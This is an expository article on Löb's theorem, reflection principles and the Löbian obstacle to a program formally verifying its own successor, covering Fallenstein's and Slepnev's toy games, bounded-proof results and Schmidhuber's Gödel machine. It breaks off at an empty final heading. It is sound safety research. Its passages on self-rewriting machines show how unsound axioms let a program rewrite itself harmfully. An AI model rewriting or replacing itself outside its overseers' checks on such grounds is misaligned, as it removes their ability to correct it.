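# Proving the safety of programs that replace themselves

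## What a formal system can prove about its own proofs

A self-replacing program can halt and let another program, its successor, take over its work. The successor may be an improved version that the first program wrote. One way to keep the handover safe is to have the first program search for a formal proof that a candidate successor does nothing forbidden, and hand over only if it finds one.

The difficulty with this scheme is logical. A successor that works the same way will act on proofs the first program has never seen, so the first program needs some assurance that those proofs' conclusions are true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that blocks the most direct way of getting that assurance. Löb's theorem is about arithmetic, but it applies to any program that reasons by formal proof, as long as the proofs can express basic facts about numbers.

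### Peano arithmetic, consistency and soundness

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a computer can check. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which *Back to Basics* (Smith, 2009) builds in two stages. The first stage, Robinson arithmetic (Q), has axioms for zero and for adding one, and equations that define addition and multiplication step by step, such as x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. The second stage adds induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is a schema, a pattern that yields one axiom for each property the language can express.

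A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, because a system can prove a false statement without proving a contradiction.

Smith shows that if a consistent system containing Q proves a Π₁ sentence, that sentence is true. A Π₁ sentence has the form "all numbers pass this check", where the check is a finite computation. For example, suppose such a system proves that a program never does anything forbidden, but the program does something forbidden at step 57. The system can reproduce the first 57 steps as a proof that the program does something forbidden. It would then prove both a claim and its negation, which a consistent system cannot do. A consistent system can still prove false claims of other forms, such as "this program eventually halts".

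### Proofs and programs as numbers

The language of PA has symbols only for numbers and operations on them, so a sentence about proofs must represent them as numbers. A text file is a sequence of bytes, which can be read as one large number. In ASCII, the text "0=0" is the bytes 48, 61 and 48, and reading them as digits in base 256 gives 3,161,392. Every sentence, proof and program gets a number in this way, called its Gödel number. Any code works provided a computer can translate between text and numbers in both directions.

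The coding is useful because arithmetic has a formula to represent any relation between numbers that a computer can decide. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, states this for any system at least as strong as Q. A formula represents a relation if the system proves that the relation holds for given numbers whenever it does, and proves that it fails whenever it doesn't. So arithmetic has a formula for "program M halts with output S after t steps" and a formula Prf(n, m) for "n is the number of a proof of the sentence whose number is m".

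The provability predicate, written □, is built from Prf. For a system T and a sentence P, □P is the arithmetical sentence "there is a number n such that Prf(n, the number of P)". It expresses "T proves P" in T's own language. A finite calculation settles whether one particular number codes a proof of P, but a search through all the numbers for such a code never ends if P has no proof.

Almost everything below rests on three properties of □, the derivability conditions:

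- **D1.** If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- **D2.** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- **D3.** T proves □P → □□P.

D1 holds because a proof of P has some definite number, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of P. D2 holds because appending a proof of P to a proof of P → Q, then adding Q as a last line, gives a proof of Q, and PA can prove that this always works. Proving D3 means carrying out the argument for D1 inside T. This takes about a dozen tedious pages, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* leaves out. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays formulated conditions of this kind in 1939, and Löb later simplified them.

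### Three claims that look alike

With □ in hand, it is easy to slide between three different claims:

- T proves P.
- T proves □P.
- T proves □P → P.

"T proves P" means that T has a finite proof whose last line is P. "T proves □P" means that T has a proof ending in □P, which could in principle establish that P has a proof without exhibiting one. "T proves □P → P" means that T proves the conditional "if P has a proof in T, then P". The conditional itself asserts neither P nor the existence of a proof of P. The schema □P → P, taken for every sentence P, is the reflection principle for T, and it expresses T's soundness in T's own language.

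Some of these claims imply others. If T proves P, then T also proves □P, by D1, and □P → P, because any conditional follows from its consequent. The inference from "PA proves □P" to "PA proves P" is also valid, but its justification comes from outside PA. PA is sound, so if it proves □P, then □P is true and a proof of P exists.

T cannot prove □P → P for any sentence P that it cannot prove. We can argue informally that every theorem of PA is true: the axioms are true and the inference rules preserve truth, so the result follows by induction on the length of proofs. Although PA has induction, it cannot carry out this argument, because the argument uses the word "true" for all arithmetical sentences at once, and no formula of arithmetic expresses that notion. Löb's theorem shows that no other argument inside T can succeed either.

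### Programs and sentences that refer to themselves

The proof of Löb's theorem needs a sentence that mentions itself, and the trick behind such sentences is easiest to see in a program. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives one in two lines of Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
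```

The first line stores a template. The second fills the template's gap, marked %r, with a quoted copy of the template. The \n becomes a line break, and the doubled percent sign becomes a single one. The output is the two lines above. This isn't circular, because the program contains only a part of itself, the template, and instructions for using it both as the text to fill in and as the text that gets quoted.

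Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 shows that a program can perform any computation on its own code, not only print it. Let M be any program that takes two inputs, the code of a program and some data x. Then there is a program Q that, given x alone, does exactly what M does when given Q's code and x. In the University of Waterloo proof, Q consists of three pieces that run in order. The first writes down the code of the other two. The second uses that code to work out the code of the first piece, then assembles the code of all three. The third piece is M, which runs on Q's complete code and x.

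The construction is also mechanical. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto state a version in which a computer can produce Q from M. Kleene made little of the result, which *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem* (2010) traces to the last two lines of a section in a short note. The theorem lets a programmer write any program as though its own source were available to it. A program that inspects candidate successors can therefore check whether one of them is a copy of itself.

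The same construction works for sentences, and the result is the diagonal lemma. For any formula F(x) about a number x, there is a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ F(the number of S). To build S, Smith starts from a formula with a gap, roughly "the sentence you get by putting the number of formula x into the gap of formula x has property F", and then puts that formula's own number into its gap. The result is S, which attributes F to the sentence produced by that same substitution, namely S itself.

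### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that expresses its own provability, so that T proves H ↔ □H. Is H provable? Nothing obvious decides it, since H looks equally comfortable true or false. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that H is provable. The earlier version of the note dealt with Henkin's sentence only, and a referee suggested the general form that now carries Löb's name:

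**If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.**

The theorem holds for PA and for any formal system T that extends it. The proof applies the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is the number of a provable sentence, then P". This yields a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Each line in the table is a theorem of T.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → P) | diagonal lemma |
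| 2 | S → (□S → P) | one direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → P)) | line 2 and D1 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → P) | line 3 and D2 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □P) | line 4 and D2 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | D3 |
| 7 | □S → □P | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □P → P | the assumption |
| 9 | □S → P | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | the other direction of line 1, with line 9 |
| 11 | □S | line 10 and D1 |
| 12 | P | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every P and show that if S is provable, then P is provable too, as we would expect from what S expresses. Line 8 uses the assumption to get from "P is provable" to "P". This makes "if S is provable, then P" a theorem. S expresses exactly this, so S is also a theorem, and P follows.

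Löb pointed out that the same reasoning gives a paradox in ordinary language. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence. If B is true, then A is true. That is all B claims, so B is true, and therefore A is true. This argument "proves" every sentence. In arithmetic, provability takes the place of truth, and the argument works only for sentences P where T proves □P → P.

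*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* ends with a puzzle that depends on line 11. The deduction theorem of ordinary logic lets one assume a sentence, derive P from it, and conclude that the assumption implies P. Applying this to Löb's theorem seems to give (□P → P) → P. Suppose P has no proof. Then □P is false, so □P → P is true, so P is true. Every unprovable sentence would therefore be true, including 2 = 1.

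The mistake is in line 11, which applies D1 to S. D1 applies only to theorems of T. If □P → P is merely an assumption, line 10 shows only that S follows from that assumption, and T may not prove S itself. T does prove the weaker statement □(□P → P) → □P, a formal version of Löb's theorem.

So T proves □P → P exactly when it proves P. For example, PA cannot prove "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", even though the conditional is true. The theorem gives no reason to doubt PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that everything PA proves is true of the numbers, but PA can prove the formal version of this fact only in the trivial cases where it already proves P.

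The gap does not affect proofs that are explicitly given. For any particular number n, Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves the sentence "if n codes a proof of P, then P". If n does code a proof of P, then PA proves P, and the conditional follows. If it does not, PA proves by calculation that it does not, and the conditional follows because its premise is false. *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (2014) accordingly ranks reflection for an explicitly given proof as strictly weaker than reflection for "some proof exists". A program with a proof in its memory can rely on the weaker kind, but it needs the stronger kind when it has to approve in advance whatever another program will prove.

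### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 follows from Löb's theorem when P is 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which expresses that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1 and is therefore inconsistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also implies, as Smith shows, that a consistent T cannot prove ¬□P, the statement that T does not prove P, for any sentence P. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a system that fails to prove even one is consistent. T can prove this implication, so if it proved ¬□P, it would also prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. PA, for example, can prove that many sentences are provable in PA, but if it is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular sentence is not. A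 weaker system cannot prove ¬□P either, because T proves everything the weaker system proves.

Gödel's theorem also provides an example of a system that is consistent but unsound. The system T, formed by adding the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" to PA, is consistent because PA cannot refute that axiom. T proves its own inconsistency, since any proof in PA is also a proof in T. So T proves □(0 = 1) but does not prove 0 = 1, which shows that an unsound system can prove □P without proving P.

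Smith works through one attempt to get around the theorem by changing what counts as a proof. A proof of P is "consistency-minded" if no proof with a smaller number leads to a sentence that directly contradicts P. In a consistent system every proof meets this condition, so the change has no effect. PA does prove that no two consistency-minded proofs contradict each other, but this gives no reassurance that PA is consistent, because the corresponding sentence is true and provable for every system, including the inconsistent ones. The new predicate also violates D2. An inconsistent system might have consistency-minded proofs of P, of P → Q and of ¬Q, so one could no longer chain accepted results together.

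People can still establish that a system is consistent, but the proof has to use something the system lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the result concerns what can be derived inside the system, and that for many systems a proof acceptable to mathematicians is possible.

### The tower PA(0), PA(1), PA(2)

The obvious response is to add the missing principle as an axiom. Let PA(0) be PA, and let PA(n + 1) be PA(n) together with the sentence "if PA(n) proves P, then P" for every sentence P. In symbols, the added sentences are □ₙP → P, where □ₙ stands for provability in PA(n). Each PA(n) is still a formal system, because a computer can recognise its axioms. If PA is sound, each PA(n) is sound too, because the sentences added at each level are then true.

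Each instance of PA's soundness is an axiom of PA(1), so PA(1) proves it in one line. The instance where P is 0 = 1 shows that PA is consistent. Each level proves the same things about every level below it. For example, PA(3) contains the reflection principles for PA(0), PA(1) and PA(2), which were added as axioms to make PA(1), PA(2) and PA(3) respectively.

PA(3) has no such axioms about itself, and it cannot derive them. It extends PA and satisfies D1 to D3, so Löb's theorem applies to it too. If PA(3) proved "if PA(3) proves P, then P" for every P, it would prove every P, including 0 = 1.

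A system can be given axioms that endorse its own proofs, but the result is useless. The recursion theorem makes it possible to specify precisely a system that consists of PA together with the axiom "if this system proves P, then P" for every P. Because these axioms give the system □P → P for every P, it proves every P by Löb's theorem.

Adding levels does not let a theory prove that whatever it proves is true. Let PA(ω) contain the axioms of all the finite levels PA(n). A proof uses finitely many axioms, so every proof in PA(ω) is already a proof in some PA(n). For each n, PA(ω) proves "if PA(n) proves P, then P". To prove "if PA(ω) proves P, then P", it would need a single proof covering all n, and Löb's theorem rules that out unless PA(ω) already proves P. One can add further levels above PA(ω). *Conservativity spectra and generalized Ignatiev model* (2022) defines such transfinite towers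 in general, using a stronger form of reflection called uniform reflection, which applies to formulas with a variable, as in "for every x, if T proves that step x is harmless, then step x is harmless".

A weaker tower adds only the statement that the level below is consistent, which works just as well for some purposes. Smith proves that adding T's consistency to T has the same effect as adding T's reflection principle for Π₁ sentences, which have the form "all numbers pass this check". The proof carries out the argument about step 57 inside the system. The claim that a program never takes a forbidden step can have this form if a finite computation can determine whether a given step is forbidden.

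A higher level is not independent evidence for a lower one. PA(1) proves PA sound because PA's soundness is one of its axioms, and a person who doubts PA has at least as much reason to doubt PA(1). The tower shows what follows for someone who already accepts PA and is willing to accept that each successive level is sound.

A program that reasons in PA(5) and accepts only successors that reason at a lower level can begin a chain of at most five replacements, because the lowest level is PA(0). Logicians have also built sequences of systems that descend forever. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes an earlier sequence by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which each system proves the next one sound, but the systems themselves are unsound. The paper replaces it with a sequence of sound systems, each of which proves only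 that the next is consistent.

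## The simplest self-replacing program, and why it rejects its own copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's first question in a talk on open problems in AI design was how, given Löb's theorem, a program could replace itself with a better one that relies on as much mathematics as the original. Benja Fallenstein turned part of this question into a game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012). A player starts with a score of one and faces an opponent called Professor Quirrell, who shows the source code of a program at the start of each round. The player can then take the winnings, self-destruct, or double down. Taking the winnings ends the game and pays out the score, while self-destructing ends the game and pays nothing. If the player doubles down, the score doubles, and the program just shown takes the player's place in the next round, when Quirrell shows another program.

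Quirrell will cause a self-destruction if he can. The player should therefore double down only on a program that never self-destructs and that doubles down only on programs with the same property. The only problem in the game is telling whether a program is safe or unsafe, not comparing how well two programs would do a job.

Vladimir Slepnev gave a simpler model in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017). Someone either offers a program X chocolate or shows it the source code of a program Y and asks whether X accepts Y as its successor. The only forbidden act is to refuse chocolate. Slepnev also gives X an oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether PA proves a given sentence. No computer can do this, but the oracle separates the logical problem from the problem of limited computing time.

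### Safety along a chain of successors

X must say yes to chocolate, and so must every program X accepts, every program that those programs accept, and so on. Defining a safe program as one that says yes to chocolate and accepts only safe successors is circular, and it leaves some cases open. Suppose a program A says yes to chocolate and accepts only exact copies of A. The definition is consistent with calling A safe, because A's only successors are then safe, but also with calling A unsafe, because A then accepts an unsafe successor. T also cannot express the definition as it stands, because a formula of arithmetic can't contain itself as a part.

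James Payor works with Slepnev's model in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) and spells out "and so on" with finite chains:

**A program X is safe if, in every finite sequence of programs that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next, every program says yes to chocolate.**

The chains that start with A are A alone, A followed by A, and so on. Every program in them outputs yes, so A is safe. Checking finite chains is enough because any refusal would occur after a finite number of replacements.

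We can now prove the circular condition, that X is safe exactly when X says yes to chocolate and accepts only safe programs. If X accepts an unsafe Y, some chain starting with Y contains a refusal, and putting X in front gives a chain from X with the same refusal, so X is unsafe too. Conversely, if a chain from X contains a refusal, either X itself refuses or the refusal comes later in the chain, in which case the program X accepted is unsafe. This argument can be formalized in PA, which the derivation of the obstacle will require.

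### Accepting what T proves safe

Let T be PA or any stronger formal system. Let B be the program that says yes to chocolate and accepts a program Y if and only if T proves that Y is safe.

B is safe if T is sound. In any chain that starts with B, B itself accepts chocolate. If another program follows B, T proves that program safe. Since everything T proves is true, the program is safe, so neither it nor any program after it refuses chocolate.

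In Fallenstein's game, the corresponding rule is safe under the weaker assumption that T is consistent. A program there is unsafe only if some finite chain ends in self-destruction, and a computer could check a complete record of such a chain. Safety is therefore a Π₁ sentence, and a consistent T proves no false Π₁ sentences.

B also accepts some useful candidates. T can prove the safety of a program that always says yes to chocolate and never accepts a successor, and of A, which accepts only its exact copy. But both are poor successors. Slepnev calls the first too restrictive and A too sensitive to details of implementation, since A would reject a copy of itself with one variable renamed. We would like B to accept a program like itself, which can judge new candidates on their merits.

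### Why T cannot prove the program safe

Let Y₀ be a program that refuses chocolate, and suppose T proves B safe. Then each line in the table is a theorem of T.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B is safe | the assumption |
| 2 | if B accepts Y₀, then Y₀ is safe | line 1 and the theorem about chains |
| 3 | B accepts Y₀ ↔ □(Y₀ is safe) | the definition of B |
| 4 | □(Y₀ is safe) → Y₀ is safe | lines 2 and 3 |
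| 5 | Y₀ is safe | line 4 and Löb's theorem |
| 6 | Y₀ is not safe | Y₀ refuses chocolate |

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so if T is consistent, it does not prove B safe. B accepts only programs that T proves safe, so it rejects its own copy, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

If T is sound, B never accepts Y₀. But "B rejects Y₀" means "T does not prove that Y₀ is safe", and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove that any given sentence is unprovable in T. So T cannot prove that B rejects Y₀, even though Y₀ is obviously bad.

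The obstacle arises even when the successor is identical to the original program. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine about to rewrite its own source code. Before the rewrite, we would want a guarantee that whatever the new version proves will be true, but the machine cannot affirm this even about the version already running.

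Rewriting B in a different style doesn't help either. The derivation uses only half of line 3, that B accepts Y₀ if T proves Y₀ safe, so it works for any program that T can show to accept everything T proves safe. This includes a faster version of B and a version that uses a stronger system. B can hand over to a program that is more cautious about its own successors, but it rejects any program that is provably at least as permissive as B.

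Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by forbidding the successor to act, so that it only proves theorems for the program that built it. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean that it can't rewrite some parts of its code. This restriction makes the problem tractable, but the program can no longer replace itself completely.

### Replacements that use up the tower

Some replacements become possible with the tower PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on, in which each level has axioms that assert the soundness of the level below. Fallenstein defines a program AI(n) for each level. When Quirrell shows it a program p, AI(n) searches the first 3↑↑↑3 theorems of PA(n), a finite number too large to write out in ordinary notation. If it finds a theorem that p is safe, it doubles down. Otherwise it takes the winnings.

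Suppose AI(7) is choosing and Quirrell shows it AI(6). From the code of AI(6), PA(7) proves that AI(6) never self-destructs and that it doubles down on p only if PA(6) proves p safe. Using its axioms about PA(6), PA(7) then proves that any such p is safe. So AI(6) accepts only safe programs, which makes AI(6) safe, and AI(7) doubles down. If Quirrell shows AI(7) its own code instead, the same argument needs axioms about PA(7), which PA(7) doesn't have.

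Suppose Quirrell shows the programs in descending order. The player doubles down on AI(7), which brings the score to 2. AI(7) accepts AI(6) for 4 points, AI(6) accepts AI(5) for 8, and the doubling continues until AI(1) accepts AI(0) for 256. AI(0) works in plain PA, which has no axioms about the soundness of any level, so if Quirrell shows it another copy of AI(0), it takes the 256 points and the game ends. A program that merely recognised its own source code would have kept doubling for as long as Quirrell showed it copies of itself.

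Starting at a higher level makes the chain of replacements longer, but the chain still ends. A program that works in PA(ω), which contains the axioms of every finite level, can accept AI(n) for any n, so its designer need not fix the chain's length in advance. But once the program has accepted AI(n), at most n further replacements can follow.

The successors also get worse at judging candidates as their levels drop. AI(7) can accept AI(5), but AI(3) has no comparable way to do so, no matter how much faster it runs. Fallenstein designed the game as a clear case where the tower fails, to test a different system, PA_K, which has a variable level instead of a fixed one.

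### Programs that search only for short proofs

Real programs have no oracle. They search for a while and then stop, as AI(n) does after its 3↑↑↑3 theorems. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, so perhaps it doesn't apply to a program that limits its search.

Let Bₖ be a version of B that accepts Y if T proves Y safe in at most k symbols, and write □ₖP for "T proves P in at most k symbols". Proving Bₖ safe takes much less than proving B safe, because only proofs of at most k symbols have to be trustworthy. There are finitely many of these, and T already proves reflection for each explicitly given proof. T therefore proves □ₖP → P by cases for every particular k and P, and it can prove Bₖ safe in the same way.

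But the number of proofs to check grows exponentially with k. A proof that lists them all is much longer than k symbols, so Bₖ never finds it. A program with a large enough limit would find it and could accept Bₖ as a successor, but then the limit shrinks with each successor, much as the level did in the tower. Bₖ can accept its own copy only if T has a proof short enough for Bₖ to find.

One natural candidate is a general argument that Bₖ is safe for every large k. T could then apply it to a particular k at little extra cost, since writing k in binary takes only about log k symbols. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) rules this out. In the theorem, P may be a sentence that mentions k:

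**If T proves that □ₖP → P holds for all k above some number, then for every sufficiently large k, T proves P in at most k symbols.**

Suppose T had a general proof that Bₖ is safe for all large k. By the reasoning in the table, T would also prove that, for all large k, □ₖ(Y₀ is safe) → Y₀ is safe. Critch's theorem would then give a proof of at most k symbols that Y₀ is safe. Bₖ would find this proof and hand over to Y₀, which refuses chocolate. But T also proves that Y₀ is unsafe, so if T is consistent, it has no general proof that Bₖ is safe for all large k.

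Critch developed the theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, in at most k symbols, that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. When FairBot plays its own copy, both cooperate if k is large, although the reasoning looks circular and one might expect both to defect. T can prove that if there is a short proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, then FairBot finds it and cooperates. This is the hypothesis of the theorem, so for large k the short proof exists. In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that such odd behaviour does not come from assuming infinite computing resources.

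Critch's theorem assumed several things about how efficiently the formal system handles proofs, including that T can verify a proof of length ℓ with another proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved the theorem for a concrete system, PA with two extra symbols for "cooperate" and "defect". They replaced the assumption of proportional length with a polynomial bound, which they proved, and checked the whole argument in the proof assistant Lean. Neither version specifies how large k has to be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a related open problem: if T proves □P → P in k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of P be?

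It is less clear whether T could still have a special proof for one particular k. A proof that Bₖ is safe has to imply that Bₖ rejects Y₀, so it has to establish that one of Bₖ's own searches fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that this can take a longer proof than any the search would consider. They describe a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that the program itself will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates; if not, it defects. No such proof exists in a sound system, because the program would find it and cooperate, making its conclusion false. So the search fails and the program defects, but T has no proof of this in k symbols or fewer.

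To prove in k symbols that Bₖ is safe, T must also prove a limited form of its own consistency. A contradiction in T of slightly under k symbols would let T prove in at most k symbols that Y₀ is safe, because anything follows from a contradiction. So if T proves in k symbols that Bₖ is safe, T also proves, in about k symbols, that T contains no contradiction of up to about k symbols. If k is a million, for example, a proof of about a million symbols would have to rule out every contradiction of up to about that length.

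Pavel Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) bounds the length of the shortest proof in T that T has no contradiction of up to n symbols. The proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, and for a suitable class of systems with finitely many axioms, its length is at most polynomial in n. These bounds allow for a proof of about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues report that whether one exists is an open question, which they call the bounded consistency problem. A successor that uses a stronger system is probably harder to approve. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) contrasts T's polynomial-length proofs of its own bounded consistency with the conjectured absence of short proofs for the next system up, T plus the axiom that T is consistent.

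So a limit on proof length turns an impossibility into an open question about whether a short enough proof exists. A designer can't rely on a general argument to get Bₖ to accept its copy, and nobody has shown that a special one would fit within the limit. Payor traces the problem to requiring a proof of some fixed length to show that future proofs of any length can be trusted, which suggests changing what the program has to prove.

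### What a replacement protocol must guarantee

We need to judge a proposed repair on several properties together, because a useless rule can still satisfy one of them. For example, a program that accepts everything would accept its own copy, and one that rejects everything would be perfectly safe.

It would be too much to ask for a rule that accepts every safe successor. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no computable rule that always gives an answer can accept all the good candidates and only those, if candidates can depend on the rule itself. The idea is easy to see in the chocolate model. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program Y that runs the rule on its own source code. Y refuses chocolate if the rule accepts it and says yes if the rule rejects it, and it never accepts a successor. If the rule accepts Y, it has accepted an unsafe program. If it rejects Y, it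 has rejected a safe one. Some safe candidates must therefore be lost, but a good protocol should still meet these six demands:

1. The program accepts only safe successors. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) calls an acceptance rule with this property sound. In the toy models, B meets this demand if T is sound.

2. The program accepts its own copy, including copies that differ only in unimportant details. This is self-acceptance, and the literature often calls it tiling. *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* adds that the program should handle its ordinary work and the design of a successor in a uniform way. Yudkowsky objected to quining on similar grounds in the discussion of Fallenstein's game. If a program has a special rule for replacing its own code, the rule does not cover a copy that the program builds out of transistors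 somewhere else.

3. The chain does not lose strength. The last program should be able to prove as much, and to accept as wide a range of successors, as the first. The descent from AI(7) to AI(0) fails here.

4. The program can accept a successor whose individual acts it cannot foresee. If it had to check every act in every possible situation, the successor would have to be much smaller than the program that built it. Yudkowsky's interest was in the opposite case, a successor with more memory and a faster processor.

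5. The task actually gets done. A player in Fallenstein's game whose programs double down for ever never self-destructs, but never collects any points either. Fallenstein dealt with this by giving Quirrell a small chance in each round of ending the game and paying out the score. In most real tasks nobody steps in to do that.

6. The code that runs is the code that the theorem describes. A proof is about a particular text, and it says nothing about a faulty translation of that text into machine instructions, or about changes that someone makes after the proof is complete. The program that checks the proof matters as well. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives four conditions under which an accepted proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe, and the first is that the verifier is sound. Since the verifier is also a program, its soundness is one more claim about code that somebody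 has to establish.

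## The Gödel machine: rewriting on proof of higher utility

The programs in the chocolate model test only whether a successor is safe. A program with real work to do also has to determine whether a successor would do the work better, and whether finding out is worth the time. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that settles both questions by proof. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code as soon as it proves that the rewrite will bring more expected utility than continuing unchanged. Utility is a number that the designer defines, usually the total reward the machine collects over its life. The rewrite can change any part of the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

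### The solver and the proof searcher

The machine runs once on a computer, for T steps. At step t, its memory is a string of bits, s(t), and the outside world is in state Env(t). The machine reads inputs from the world, some of which count as rewards, and writes outputs that can change the world, such as signals to a robot's motors.

Two programs share the processor. The solver does the ordinary work and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The searcher generates candidate rewrites, each a program called a switchprog, and looks for proofs about what would happen if the machine ran them. A switchprog can overwrite the solver, the searcher or both.

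The searcher runs programs that write proofs, called proof techniques, because a short program can produce a long proof. Going through all proofs in order of length would take time exponential in the length of the proof it needs. Each technique w has a weight P(w), which shrinks as the technique gets longer. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose weight is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for at most 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. If a technique needs f steps to produce its proof, the search therefore takes roughly f / P(w) steps to find that proof.

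A technique can change the current proof only through a few fixed instructions. It can append an axiom, apply an inference rule to two earlier lines, or delete a line to free memory. It can also record part of the machine's memory as a theorem, such as "bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555", without deriving this from the initial state. That instruction does nothing if the bits might change while the machine reads them. Since no instruction can add an invalid line, a finished proof needs no separate check. Another instruction sets switchprog, and another tests whether the last line of the proof justifies running it.

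### What the axioms describe

The hardware axioms describe how each machine instruction changes the memory. One might specify that the instruction pointer goes up by one unless a certain bit indicates a jump. Other axioms give the costs of instructions and the rewards attached to inputs. The environment axioms describe how the world responds to outputs, often by listing a set M of probability distributions that might govern it. The machine also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability theory.

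The initial state axioms give the contents of memory at step 1, including the machine's own code and therefore the axioms themselves. The axioms can describe themselves without circularity for the same reason that a quine can print its own source code.

Finally, the utility axioms define the goal. Schmidhuber's typical choice is

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E_μ is the expected value when the world follows the distribution μ. The formula adds up the expected rewards from the present step to the end of the machine's lifetime. Searching for proofs uses steps that could have earned rewards, so the formula accounts for the time spent searching.

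### The target theorem

A single bit in memory, switchbit, starts at 0. The searcher looks for a proof of the following inequality for some step t₁ in the near future:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The left side is the expected utility of running switchprog at t₁. The right side is the expected utility of leaving the code alone while the searcher keeps looking for other candidates. When the machine has a proof, it checks that enough time remains before t₁, sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and then runs switchprog.

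In Schmidhuber's example of an easy case, pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward, and the solver begins with a long set-up phase. Suppose the machine's life lasts 1,000 steps, t₁ is 120, each press takes one step and earns one point, and the solver earns nothing until its set-up ends at step 900. The searcher generates a switchprog that takes 10 steps to replace all the software with a loop that presses the lever.

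If the machine switches, it rewrites its code in steps 121 to 130 and presses the lever in steps 131 to 1,000, for 870 points. If it does not switch, the solver alone would earn 100 points in the last 100 steps. But the searcher might also find another switchprog, perhaps a better one, and the proof has to allow for this. Suppose the machine can prove from its own code that preparing another switch takes at least 20 steps. Then, if it does not switch now, it cannot press the lever before step 141 and can earn at most 860 points. This is less than 870, so the target theorem holds, and the machine can prove it without predicting what else the searcher would have found.

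### The optimality theorem and its assumptions

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem covers any utility function that the axioms can express:

**If the machine switches after proving a target theorem, the expected utility of running switchprog then is higher than that of waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.**

The proof compares the machine's two options at t₁, switching and continuing to search. The value of searching already includes every switchprog that the searcher might find later. If waiting for one of these were better, the right side of the inequality would be at least as large as the left, and the machine could not have proved the target theorem.

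The theorem as stated assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak. The proof goes from "the axioms prove the inequality" to "the inequality is true", and that step requires the axioms to be sound. Suppose an axiom assigns one point to each press of the lever, but each press actually subtracts a point. The axioms don't contradict each other, so the machine proves the same theorem as before, switches, and loses 870 points.

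A false axiom can also make the system inconsistent later. The machine records its inputs as theorems, and if one contradicts an environment axiom, the system can prove any statement, including the target theorem for any switchprog. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of this trouble, because a surprising input does not contradict a prediction with a probability below one.

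In the theorem, a switch is "optimal" only compared with waiting for whatever this particular searcher would find, given the utility function, the axioms and the time left. A far better program may exist that the searcher would not find before the end of the machine's life. The theorem also applies only to switches that take place, so it holds even for a machine that never proves a target theorem and so never switches.

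Optimality also does not guarantee safety in the sense of the chocolate model. A Gödel machine avoids a forbidden act only to the extent that its utility function penalizes the act, and it will accept a small risk of committing one if the expected reward is large enough. To meet the first demand on a replacement protocol, that the program accept only safe successors, the designer would have to write into the utility function a prohibition that no reward could outweigh.

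### Which rewrites the machine can justify

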